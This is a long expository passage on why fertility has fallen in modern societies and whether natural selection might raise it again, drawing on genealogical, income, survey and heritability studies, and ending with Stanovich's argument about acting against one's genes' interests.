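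The number of children also seems to matter over much longer periods. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used historical genealogies from two Swiss populations to estimate the genetic contributions of 2,230 people about ten generations after they were born. The number of children these people had still affected their expected contributions. This historical evidence does not cover people who limit their families with modern contraception.

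So most people in rich societies who stop at two children when they could raise four are probably lowering their fitness, which is divergence in sense (b). Whether selection will raise fertility again depends on how heritable differences in family size are.

### The cost of a sibling in Iceland

Having many siblings can still reduce how many children a person has. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used a national genealogy to analyse 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. Iceland went through the demographic transition, the change from high mortality and fertility to low mortality and fertility, only after the Second World War, so the data come from a poor society of fishers and sheep farmers without modern contraceptives.

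Each additional sibling was associated with 0.07 fewer children over a person's lifetime and a lifespan about nine months shorter. People without siblings had 2.71 children on average, compared with 2.18 for people with ten siblings.

It is easy to work out roughly what this cost would mean for parents. Let N be the number of children a couple has and R the number of children an only child would go on to have. Each of the N children has N − 1 siblings, so the couple's expected number of grandchildren is

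N × (R − 0.07 × (N − 1))

The table uses R = 2.5, which is close to Lynch's averages for people with few siblings. Its last column multiplies each family size by the average number of children Lynch found for people from families of that size.

| Children (N) | Grandchildren by the formula | Grandchildren from Lynch's averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
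| 6 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| 11 | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| 18 | 23.6 | – |
| 24 | 21.4 | – |

When a family with N children has one more, the parents gain that child's children as grandchildren, but each of the existing N children has 0.07 fewer children on average. The net gain is 2.5 − 0.14N grandchildren, which reaches zero when N is about 18.

The estimate that eighteen was the best number of children for an Icelandic farmer is not credible. Families that large were so rare that the figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond most of the evidence. The formula assumes that the fifteenth sibling does no more harm to the other children than the second, and it leaves out the effect of eighteen pregnancies on the mother. The calculation also compares different families. Couples who raised eleven children may have been healthier than their neighbours or had better land, which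 would make the disadvantages of a large family look smaller than they were.

Lynch discusses a bias in the opposite direction. If parents had more children to replace those who died, large families would have had high mortality even if family size didn't cause it. He doubts that this explains the whole pattern, partly because differences in birth spacing don't account for the similarities between siblings.

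Wealth probably changes the answer too, but Lynch had no data on it. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to study 437 Finnish women born between 1709 and 1815, who averaged 6.6 births. In families that owned land, the number of grandchildren kept rising with the number of births. In landless families, the gain from each extra birth began to shrink after about seven, because a smaller proportion of the children survived to have children themselves. An average for all of Iceland could therefore hide poor families for whom the best number of children was much lower than eighteen.

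Comparing two children with three is safer because it requires no assumptions about enormous families. Let c be how many fewer children a person has for each sibling. Two children produce 2 × (R − c) grandchildren and three produce 3 × (R − 2c), so stopping at two yields at least as many grandchildren only if c is R/4 or more. With R = 2.5, c must be at least 0.625, about nine times the Icelandic figure. The comparison still relies on a figure from a society very unlike modern Sweden or South Korea.

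Evidence from other societies before the demographic transition supports the same conclusion. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, a review, reports that high fertility often reduced children's chances of survival, but rarely so much that having fewer births would have left parents with more surviving children. Limiting births seems even less likely to increase the number of surviving children where nearly all of them survive.

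### Income and children in modern Sweden

Vining's reversal is not a permanent feature of rich societies. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022) uses tax and birth records to compare how much Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 had earned or received over their adult lives with how many children they had. Adding up income over many years avoids a problem in earlier research, which might count a future surgeon as poor at 27 or a mother as poor during a year at home with a baby.

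Richer men had more children in every cohort. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children, while men in the higher groups averaged well over two. Men with the very highest incomes averaged close to 3.5 children in the 1940 birth cohort and close to 2.5 in later cohorts.

The pattern for women changed over time. Among women born in 1940, those with higher incomes had somewhat fewer children, as Vining would have expected. Among women born in 1960, those with the lowest incomes had the fewest children, and fertility was highest at incomes a little above the median. The link between income and fertility was also clearly positive for women born in 1970, although the records covered them only to age 42.

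These figures don't show that money causes people to have children. Having children also affects income, and the Swedish state pays child allowances to the mother by default, which raises her disposable income. The link for women is weaker when only earnings from work are counted. Even so, women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more than childless women, despite spending more than two years out of work on average. The women with five children had earned the least.

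Sweden may also be unusual. Broad studies of the United States over the past fifty years still find that people with higher incomes have fewer children. The Swedish pattern also isn't entirely new for men. Goodman and colleagues found that among Swedish men born between 1915 and 1929, sons of high-status parents had more children than sons of low-status parents, mostly because fewer of them remained childless.

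One of Vining's objections to sociobiology doesn't apply where rich people have more children than poor people. But even there, people may still have fewer children than would maximize their fitness. The richest Swedish men in the later cohorts could have afforded many more than two or three. If the linear relationship between number of children and long-term fitness found in Uppsala holds for them, those who stopped at two had about half the long-term fitness they would have had with four.

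## Why people in modern societies want few children

If small families usually leave fewer descendants, as the Uppsala registers suggest, evolutionary researchers have to explain why people choose them. Colleran compares twelve evolutionary hypotheses and sorts them by whether they explain how low fertility began, how it spread or why it lasts. This helps because a hypothesis can be right about why villagers copied their schoolteacher without explaining why the schoolteacher had only one child. Four of the hypotheses differ on whether people's goals have changed.

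### Sex and status used to be enough

Many evolutionary psychologists regard low fertility as a mismatch between people's goals, which have stayed the same, and their changed circumstances. In this view, people who wanted sex and status once tended to have large families even if they had no strong desire for many children. Contraceptives now let people have sex without conceiving, and the pursuit of status takes up years of study and work.

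This explains quite well why people accept small families. Parents of three don't crave a fourth child as they crave food when they are hungry. It is also consistent with how quickly fertility fell. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, calculates that Asian economies such as Singapore and South Korea took only about twenty years to go from more than five children per woman to two or fewer, which is far too fast for selection to have altered people's inherited motives. But none of the rival explanations requires genetic change either, so the speed of the decline doesn't favour this one over them.

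The timing of fertility declines is harder to explain by access to contraception. France's early decline is one example, and Albania's is a more recent one. According to Aitken, Albanian fertility fell from about 6.5 children per woman in 1960 to 2.0 in 2002, even though the government banned all contraception until 1992. In the United States, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde points out in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, people already had plenty of contraception in 2000, when the fertility rate was about 1.9. It has since fallen to about 1.57.

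If people have no evolved preference about family size, they could as easily have five children as one, so something else must explain the number they choose.

### Spending more on each child

Hillard Kaplan, who led the study of men in Albuquerque, argues that parents evolved to invest in their children's abilities because foragers take a long time to develop the strength, skill and local knowledge they need. Such investment presumably helped only up to a point, since a child who already knew every edible root nearby gained little from further teaching about them. In a wage economy, however, another year of education can nearly always lead to a better job. Parents who respond as their ancestors did will therefore keep spending on each child, and so can afford fewer children.

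Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, models parents with a fixed budget who decide how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. Schooling costs money and shortens a child's working life, but makes each working year more productive. The parents try to maximize their children's total output.

The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers. The parents have 480 units to spend, and each year of a child's life costs one unit. They can also buy each child 15 years of schooling for 40 units, which raises the child's output from one unit per working year to two.

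| Length of life | Schooling | Cost per child | Number of children | Output per child | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | None | 40 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| 40 years | 15 years | 80 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| 80 years | None | 80 | 6 | 80 | 480 |
| 80 years | 15 years | 120 | 4 | 130 | 520 |

Schooling is a bad investment if people live to 40, but if they live to 80, they work long enough to repay it, and parents do better with four educated children than with six uneducated ones. Parents who wanted as many children as possible would never pay for schooling, and this also holds in Itao's full model. Parents in the model choose education because Itao assumes that they care about their children's economic output rather than their own genetic fitness. Itao defends this assumption partly by citing the Uppsala study.

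Itao also examined records from 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Until about 1950, birth rates roughly halved with each doubling of life expectancy. Since then, they have halved with each additional 12 years or so of life expectancy. We would expect this steeper fall if parents had started having fewer children so they could educate each one more, but national averages can't show that parents did this.

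There is better evidence, including the Uppsala study, that small families help children get ahead. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* concludes that we can clearly interpret limiting births as a strategy for investing more in each child only once the demographic transition begins. Before then, much of the danger to children came from disease and other hazards that parents could do little about.

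The economist Matthias Doepke and colleagues report that models based on the quantity-quality trade-off no longer perform very well, and that the link between income and fertility has flattened in rich countries and in some cases reversed (Marginal Revolution, *New developments in the economics of fertility*, 2022). In *A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition*, Calles and Vogl (2026) find that the experience of successive generations of women in Latin America challenges theories centred on women's work and children's education, and fits better with theories that emphasize the women's own education.

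On Kaplan's account, parents still want capable, successful children, as their ancestors did, but they can now spend almost any amount on that goal. A couple might therefore stop at two so that they can pay for university, without caring any less about children.

### Copying people who gave up children for position

A woman's own education could also reduce her fertility by changing whom she admires. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how culture evolves, argue that people evolved to copy those who are successful or respected. Copying saves a lot of trial and error, but people often can't easily tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so they may copy habits that had nothing to do with it.

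Prestigious jobs often go to people who have spent years on training and work that they could have spent raising children. These people are also more visible than most parents. Suppose a teacher has one child and her neighbour has four. If the teacher has 30 new pupils a year for 30 years, 900 children see how she lives. If one in a hundred imitates her, nine people take up her way of life, while the neighbour can pass hers on to at most four children of her own.

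Colleran describes several mathematical models of how low fertility spreads. In one, a preference for contraception spreads even though selection strongly favours high fertility, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too closely to the old norm. In another, groups with little education adopt small families through contact with more educated groups.

If copying is the main cause, low fertility should start among prestigious people, spread through social contact and remain rare in closed communities. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, do often have large families, unlike most Americans. There is also some evidence that low fertility spreads between countries. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) reports that, after controlling for income, a country is more likely to begin its fertility decline when geographically and culturally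 close countries have already begun theirs.

Neighbouring countries could also change at similar times because they acquired the same technology, even if nobody copied anyone else's family size. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2024) describes a similar pattern and reproduces the timing of the declines with a model in which production and medical technologies spread outward from Great Britain. Parents in the model respond by choosing how many children to have and how much education to give them.

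The evidence on individuals is mixed too. Colleran reports strong effects consistent with cultural transmission in populations at later stages of the transition, but ambiguous results from studies of how contraception spreads through social networks. A more recent test, *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important*, found that people's own characteristics predicted their fertility preferences better than their networks did. This counts against a strong influence from friends and family, but it doesn't rule out earlier influences. One of those characteristics might be a long education, during which a person had many childless or one-child teachers to imitate.

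Most of the models also assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they don't explain why this began. The assumption is now false in some places. Richer Swedish men have more children than poorer ones, and Fernández-Villaverde tells Thompson that rich suburban families are the ones having children in the United States. If people mainly copied the family size of higher-status people, this should be raising births among everyone else. A defender of the models could reply that people instead copy the long educations and late marriages of higher-status people, and have fewer children as a result.

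If this account is right, at least one goal has changed, because people have learned to want a small family. They still have the older tendency to admire and copy successful people, but it now leads them to a different goal.

### Fewer relatives asking about babies

Lesley Newson and colleagues emphasize a change in whom people talk to. They propose that people encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else. An aunt, unlike a colleague, has a genetic interest in her niece's children. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, this slight bias and natural selection can together maintain a norm of large families. When people leave for school or work, they talk more to non-relatives, and over time the norm shifts towards smaller families.

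This suggests a way to test the theory against its rivals. Women who move away from their relatives should come to want fewer children than similar women who stay, even if they have the same income and education. The number of children people want should also fall gradually, since each generation learns from one that encourages having children slightly less than the one before it.

Studies of historical Finland have examined links between living relatives and fertility. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* reports that the average number of children fell from 5.4 in the 1870s to 3.5 in the 1900s. Women whose mother or mother-in-law was around did not start having children at a significantly different age from other women, either before or during the transition. In *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland*, a study of people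 born between 1752 and 1879, the link between living relatives and fertility depended on resources. Colleran notes that the effects of kin vary a great deal and that relatives can have conflicting interests in a woman's reproduction. For example, a mother-in-law might prefer help on the farm to another grandchild.

None of this refutes Newson's theory, which is about the share of relatives among all the people someone talks to. A woman could have a living mother and still spend most of her day with strangers in a factory. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that relatives generally push people towards larger families. If the theory is right, the desire for a large family was never a fixed part of human nature, and people had it partly because their relatives kept recommending large families.

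### The fall among poorer women

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) find in *Terra Incognita* that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women. This challenges the impression that these explanations work best for well-paid couples with demanding careers. They divide the fertility history of each of 236 countries since 1950 into a component common to all countries and a trend specific to that one. The common component peaked in 1978. Today the countries' own trends push fertility down, with 219 of them negative and none levelling off.

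Fernández-Villaverde's favourite example is Guatemala, where the fertility rate has fallen from about 3.9 to below two in twenty years. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline*, by Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, finds that younger and less educated women contributed most to the fall in fertility across the region between 2000 and 2022.

This is hard to explain if people have fewer children because they have become rich. It is easier to explain with the theories above, since none of them strictly requires wealth. Kaplan's reason for stopping at two children also applies to a poor mother who expects her son to need a secondary-school certificate. The copying theory also predicts that less educated women will start having fewer children some time after more educated women do. Contraception may also have reached poor women late. Marginal Revolution raises this possibility in response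 to the paper, noting that birth control is often harder to get in practice than it looks.

*New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick on three popular explanations for the fall in fertility. They think smartphones speed up the fall more than cause it. Housing prices have an ambiguous effect, because rising prices make owners richer and renters poorer. The third explanation is changing preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction".

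They then conjecture that modernity itself is the cause. In a society built around large organizations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive, and people lose little by having none. Women's roles outside the home have also changed more than men's roles inside it.

Because people have children in whole numbers, a few changed decisions can make a big difference to the average. Suppose 15 of 100 women have no children, 15 have one, 45 have two and 25 have three, which is an average of 1.8. Now suppose 20 of the women with three stop at two instead, and 15 of the women with two have none. The average falls to 1.3, although 65 of the 100 women have as many children as before.

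The conjecture fits the breadth of the decline, since schools, offices and credentials have spread to poor countries as well. But so has almost everything else blamed for low fertility, which makes "modernity" very hard to test. The conjecture also overlaps with Kaplan's account, in which credentials are much of what makes children expensive. Only half of the conjecture fits the older data from Latin America. Onofri and colleagues compared women born in the mid-1950s with those born in the mid-1970s, and found that fertility fell mainly because mothers had fewer children, not because more women had none.

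If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, changes in the drawbacks of having a third child and of having no children could make fertility fall a long way, even if people like children as much as before.

### Wanting few and being unable to have more

The explanations so far apply to people who choose to have a small family, but others have fewer children than they wanted. A couple who wanted three children and had one after years of fertility treatment have probably lost fitness, which is divergence in sense (b). Their small family doesn't show that they wanted anything at odds with having descendants, and it isn't a case of (c), where people understand the loss and endorse it.

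Survey evidence suggests that both groups are large enough to matter. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley et al., 2026) compared American women of different generations at the same ages. The desire to have children fell sharply, but only in Generation Z, the youngest generation in the data. Medical difficulty in having children rose in every generation after the baby boomers. So in the generations between the baby boomers and Generation Z, women became less likely to have children, but the share who wanted them did not fall comparably. Many of the Generation Z women were still young when surveyed and may change their minds.

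In China, the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023, according to a 2026 analysis of survey data cited by Thompson. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) also finds a fall in the number of children people intend to have. The biggest contributor was that fewer people believed men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. This mattered most among less educated women, which would help explain why fertility has fallen so much in this group, the one that wealth-based theories fit worst.

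Changes in housework and conflict between work and family contributed little to the fall in the number of children people intend to have, but they could still prevent people from having as many as they intend. In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), the economist Claudia Goldin argues that men often benefit from traditional roles that women would benefit from abandoning. If a woman doubts that any likely husband will share the work at home, she may decide against children, or wait for a better prospect until it is too late to have them. Goldin concludes that such matching problems have kept fertility lower than it would otherwise be. Aitken says that many women who delay having children have smaller families than they would like, because fertility drops sharply after about 38.

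Some people also have more children than they want. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) reports that the American teenage birth rate has fallen by about 70% since the early 1990s. Many teenage pregnancies are unintended, so part of that fall probably reflects young women getting better at avoiding pregnancy when they already wanted to.

Averages of desired and actual family size are hard to interpret. If half of all women want three children and have two, and the other half want one and have two, both averages are two, even though no woman has the number she wants. People may also take their circumstances into account when they say how many children they want. A woman in Seoul who says she wants one child might have said three if flats and tutors were cheap.

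Kearney and Levine attribute the fall in births in rich countries to "shifting priorities" rather than to a simple change in preferences or a direct response to prices. Norms about work, parenting and leisure have changed together, and young adults have more to do with their time and money than earlier generations had. A woman may therefore like babies as much as her grandmother did but have fewer because she also wants a career that her grandmother was never offered.

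## Whether natural selection will raise fertility again

A woman who wants a career and two children will usually have fewer descendants than one who wants five children. If their daughters take after them, women who want large families will gradually become more common. Low fertility would then last only until selection had adjusted people's motives to a world with contraception.

Before reliable contraception, how much a woman wanted children probably made little difference to how many she had, so selection did little to favor a stronger wish for children. People now have much more control over family size, so a stronger wish is more likely to lead to more children.

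### How far children resemble their parents

Selection can change people's wishes only if differences in those wishes are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a particular population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put the heritability of the number of children people have in modern societies at 0.2 to 0.4. Among Danish women, it was close to zero before the demographic transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it, as we would expect if birth control allowed inherited differences in how many children people want to affect how many they have. In the United States, Rodgers and Doughty found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires,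 ideals and expectations about having children.

Parents also pass on habits and beliefs, and the resemblance in family size between parents and children can change over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France the link between a woman's family size and her parents' was roughly half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries have found a stable or strengthening link.

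To see what heritability could do to future fertility, Collins and Page changed one part of the United Nations' population model. In the UN version, a country that has been through the demographic transition fluctuates around a long-term average fertility rate. Collins and Page replaced that average with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in f per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is heritability, and θ is the average family size across all children. Each family is counted once for every child in it, so θ is higher than f. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2, but θ is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5.

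Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always one child more than f. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation. They project a fertility rate of 2.46 for Europe and 2.21 for the world by the end of this century, compared with 1.83 and 1.82 in the UN projection.

The gain would be smaller if most people had similar numbers of children, because the gap between θ and f equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) gives figures for 31 primary-school teachers in a small Polish town in 1978, who averaged 2.65 children with a variance of 0.72. Their gap was about 0.27, so the same heritability would add only 0.08 children per generation. The sample is tiny and unusual, but a strong two-child norm would also reduce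 the gain in a whole country.

### What genome studies find

Studies of DNA give much lower estimates of heritability than twin studies do. In *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture*, Young, Erten and colleagues (2026) estimated that common genetic variants account for 2.2% of the variation in number of children, using data from 785,604 people. The estimate was 2.7% in family-based data, which better separate genetic effects from upbringing because they take parents' genes into account. A sample of 4,602 Dutch women gave 12.8%, but with a standard error of 9.8 percentage points, so the true figure there could easily be close to zero.

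If common variants explain 2.7% of the variation, a woman whose variants put her one standard deviation above average would have about 0.16 standard deviations more children, or roughly 0.2 of a child if the standard deviation is 1.3. This is the combined effect of all the common variants, so a typical single variant has a minute effect.

In Collins and Page's equation, a heritability of 0.027 adds 0.027 children per generation. At that rate, fertility would take about 22 generations, or more than 600 years, to rise from 1.5 to 2.1. With a heritability of 0.3, it would take two generations.

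The 2.7% figure is probably too low for any one population, because it leaves out rare variants, which twin studies capture, and because studies that pool many countries can miss variants whose effects differ from place to place. But a variant that raises fertility in one generation and has no effect in the next can't produce a lasting recovery, so 2.7% may be the better guide for a forecast over centuries.

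The variants that selection now favours may also have little to do with wanting children. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) uses polygenic scores for 409,629 British people. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effects were concentrated among poorer people, younger parents and people not living with a partner. Some of the favoured variants may raise fertility by making early or unplanned pregnancy more likely, and better contraception would remove that advantage.

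### When children leave

Even if the tendency to have large families is partly inherited, people with that tendency won't necessarily become the majority. Suppose a population begins with 100 women of a high-fertility type, who have four children each, and 900 of a low-fertility type, who have 1.4 on average. Half of all children are girls, and all the girls grow up. Daughters of low-fertility women always keep their mother's type, but some daughters of high-fertility women switch. The table shows the number of women in each generation, and how many are high-fertility, for three rates at which daughters of high-fertility women keep their mother's type.

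| Generation | 90% keep it | 60% keep it | 40% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| 1 | 180 of 830 | 120 of 830 | 80 of 830 |
| 2 | 324 of 815 | 144 of 737 | 64 of 685 |
| 3 | 583 of 992 | 173 of 703 | 51 of 563 |
| 4 | 1,050 of 1,452 | 207 of 717 | 41 of 460 |
| 5 | 1,890 of 2,381 | 249 of 771 | 33 of 376 |

At 90%, average fertility reaches about 3.5 children per woman by the fifth generation. At 60%, it reaches 2.2 and can never exceed 2.4. At 40%, it stays at about 1.6, and the population keeps shrinking even though a tenth of the women initially had four children each.

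*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition under which a high-fertility type shrinks. This happens when p × F is less than 1, where p is the share of high-fertility women's daughters who keep the type and F is the number of daughters each of these women has. If each has two daughters, the type shrinks when fewer than 50% of the daughters keep it.

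Daughters of low-fertility women can also switch to high fertility, but this may not be enough to stop the population from shrinking. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women have an 80% chance of having high fertility themselves, and daughters of low-fertility women have a 25% chance. Mothers and daughters would have noticeably similar family sizes, yet the population would shrink by about 1% per generation in the long run.

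The condition assumes that switching is permanent, which fits a religion or a way of life better than a gene. A woman who leaves a strict church still carries her parents' gene variants and can pass them on. If those variants made her want a large family, leaving the church wouldn't end their advantage.

### The Amish and other religious groups

The Amish are the best-known group that might pass the test. Amish women have about six children on average, and most estimates suggest that 85% or more of Amish children join the church as adults. If each woman has three daughters, the group grows as long as more than a third of them stay, so the Amish are far above the threshold. They have grown from several thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000 now, doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, they would pass the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

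That requires both fertility and retention to stay high while the Amish grow from a small minority into a large part of the economy. Fertility can fall even when a group keeps its members and its faith. The Hutterites once averaged more than ten children per family and now have about half as many, although they still live in religious colonies.

The evidence for a recovery is weaker among less strict religious people. Arenberg and colleagues report that Americans who attend services have more children than those who don't, but that completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Elsewhere, fertility fell in 46 of 48 countries, most of them developing, and in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and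 rural or urban residence.

Large families can still slow a decline in fertility by contributing a larger share of the next generation. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* finds evidence of this in 40 developing countries, where changes in the make-up of the population first sped up the decline and later slowed it.

### New ways of living

The calculations so far leave out how quickly people can adopt new lifestyles from non-relatives. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the fall in fertility as a cultural process in which people get their preferences from their parents but can adopt a lifestyle from anyone. Until someone lives in a way that involves having few children, people who would prefer such a life have no one to copy. Once someone does, the lifestyle spreads quickly among them and fertility falls. People who still prefer large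 families after seeing the alternative then produce a growing share of each generation, and fertility rises again.

Kolk and colleagues find that fertility can stay low indefinitely instead of recovering if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, because each one appeals to some of the people who resisted the last. Colleran summarizes this hypothesis as lifestyle innovation being faster than natural selection.

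American fertility has fallen by more than 0.3 children per woman since 2000, which would cancel a whole generation's gain from selection even with a heritability of 0.3. Collins and Page acknowledge that new lifestyles or technologies could delay the recovery. But they argue that people who still have large families have already been exposed to contraception, careers for women and low child mortality, so reducing their fertility would take a different kind of influence. This argument is reasonable for the Amish, who deliberately reject much of modern life, but less convincing for groups whose fertility is still falling.

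Forecasts of an imminent recovery have done badly. Collins and Richards proposed in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012) that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement level. The rise didn't last in the United States, one of 18 countries where Aitken says the decline had seemed to reverse. Only fourteen years have passed since the paper, about half a generation, so this counts against its timing more than against the idea that natural selection will raise fertility. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) projects that fertility will recover modestly by 2038 in the countries where it is lowest, but that very low fertility will spread to more countries.

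Selection can also favour a behaviour that is becoming less common. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* points out that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet over the second half of the twentieth century women in Europe and the United States began having children much later. Genetic variants that favour early births may have been spreading during that time, while education and careers delayed births by more than the variants advanced them.

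### Could selection make it harder to have children?

People who want more children will have them only if they are biologically able to. Biologists call this capacity fecundity, and use fertility to mean the number of children people actually have. If nearly everyone wants two children, a woman who conceives within a month and a woman who needs a year will usually both have two. Selection then does little to remove genetic variants that slow conception, and fertility treatment lets some people pass on variants that would once have left them childless. Aitken calls the possible result a "post-transition trap", because a society that later wanted more children might struggle to have them.

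Henneberg and Rühli think harmful mutations are already making more people infertile. They calculate that childlessness due to infecundity rose from about 5% in 1900 to 15% in recent years, and will reach 100% around 2300. Their calculation doesn't support this conclusion. For ten genes, they add √(μ/s) to the rate of childlessness in every generation, where μ is the mutation rate and s is the strength of selection. This is the standard formula for how common a harmful recessive variant is when mutation and selection balance, not for how much more common it becomes each generation. With their mutation rate of one in 100,000, harmful copies of each gene would become only about 0.001 percentage points more common per generation if selection ended completely, and a recessive variant affects only people who have two copies.

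A slower decline in fecundity is possible, but Henneberg and Rühli themselves call the empirical evidence equivocal. About 5% of couples were infertile or childless before industrialization, compared with more than 10% now, but researchers have measured this in different ways and many couples now start trying later. If people wanted more children again, some of the old selection for fecundity would also return. For example, a woman who wants five children and starts at 30 would not have enough time if each took two years to conceive.

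### What people would come to want

If selection did raise fertility, it would favour whatever heritable traits led to more descendants in the conditions of the time. People might want babies more strongly, feel that two children were too few, or lose interest in long educations. Divergence in sense (b), where behaviour lowers fitness, would shrink as people had more of the children they could afford.

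Divergence in sense (a) would remain, because a stronger desire for children is still a proximate goal, not a desire for fitness. That desire would also be open to a new mismatch, as sexual desire was. For example, a woman who had mainly inherited an urge to look after something small and helpless could satisfy it by caring for a dog.

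## Stanovich on acting against the interests of one's genes

If selection did give people a stronger wish for children, they would still have to decide whether to act on it. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made a similar point in *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 Oxford lecture. He argued that the struggle for existence had shaped human beings but was no guide to how they should live, and that societies made moral progress by fighting it instead of imitating it. Richard Dawkins likewise ended *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that people alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators".

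Huxley and Dawkins were mostly concerned with how people treat one another. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who studies reasoning, borrows Dawkins's phrase to argue that someone who simply follows their evolved inclinations may be serving their genes against their own interests.

### The argument in four steps

The argument goes roughly like this:

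1. What spreads a person's genes can differ from what is good for the person.
2. Fast, automatic mental processes pursue many goals that people have only because those goals helped to spread their ancestors' genes.
3. Slower, analytic thinking can represent a person's own goals and override the automatic response.
4. When the two conflict, the person has reason to act on their own goals.

Suppose Ruth, who is 60 and has grown-up children, hears from her doctor that she is close to developing diabetes. At a birthday party that evening, someone offers her a second slice of chocolate cake.

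The first step in Stanovich's argument is that people exist because their ancestors' bodies were good at getting genes copied. This is closer to the truth than the common belief that genes exist to make copies of us, since a child gets only half of a parent's genes and a descendant five generations on has about one thirty-second of them. A gene can spread whether or not its carriers live long or enjoy themselves. If Ruth avoids diabetes, she might live to 90 instead of 75, which would matter enormously to her but would probably make very little difference to the spread of her genes.

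Stanovich divides goals into those that serve both the genes and the person, those that serve only the genes, and those that serve only the person. Most everyday goals serve both. For example, people want to avoid walking into trees, and doing so also helps them survive and have children. Playing chess for pleasure usually serves only the person. An affair might serve only a man's genes if it produced a child but ended his marriage and lost him his job.

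Ruth's second slice of cake doesn't fit any of these categories well. A taste for sugar and fat helped spread her ancestors' genes, but eating more cake now won't help spread hers. Like many of Stanovich's examples, this is a case of mismatch. The affair is a better example of a conflict with present fitness. Stanovich's argument can cover both, because it only requires that selection shaped the mechanism by a criterion other than the person's good.

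### Short and long leashes

Stanovich calls the fast processes TASS, short for The Autonomous Set of Systems. They include hunger, fear and face recognition, as well as habits that people have practised until they became automatic. They all start when the right trigger appears, without a decision. Ruth sees the cake and wants it, and remembering what the doctor told her doesn't make the craving go away.

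Selection also produced a more flexible kind of control. In a review with the same title as the book, *The Robot's Rebellion*, Blackmore explains this with the image of a leash, taken from the biologist E. O. Wilson's claim that genes keep culture on a leash. A driver controls a car from moment to moment, but signals take too long to reach a Mars rover for engineers to steer it that way, so they give it some general goals and enough intelligence to work out the details. A bacterium is on a short leash, since its genes may specify quite precisely what it does in given conditions. Animals that live longer and meet more varied situations need a longer leash. People have both kinds of control, so Ruth can crave cake and plan her diet at the same time.

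Prospect's review uses a story about someone who wants to be frozen for 500 years and builds a robot to keep their body safe. The builder can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to think for itself, but it might then develop its own aims and abandon the body. The robot represents people, and the builder represents their genes.

The comparison is useful as long as readers don't take the builder literally, since no designer decided to trust people with more freedom. Ancestors who could work out what to do in unfamiliar situations left more descendants than those who couldn't, and those descendants can use the same ability for things that have nothing to do with reproduction.

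### How Ruth can refuse the cake

Evans and Stanovich (2013) say that the fast processes supply a default response, which people carry out unless slower reasoning intervenes. Slower reasoning lets people think about hypothetical situations and relies heavily on working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

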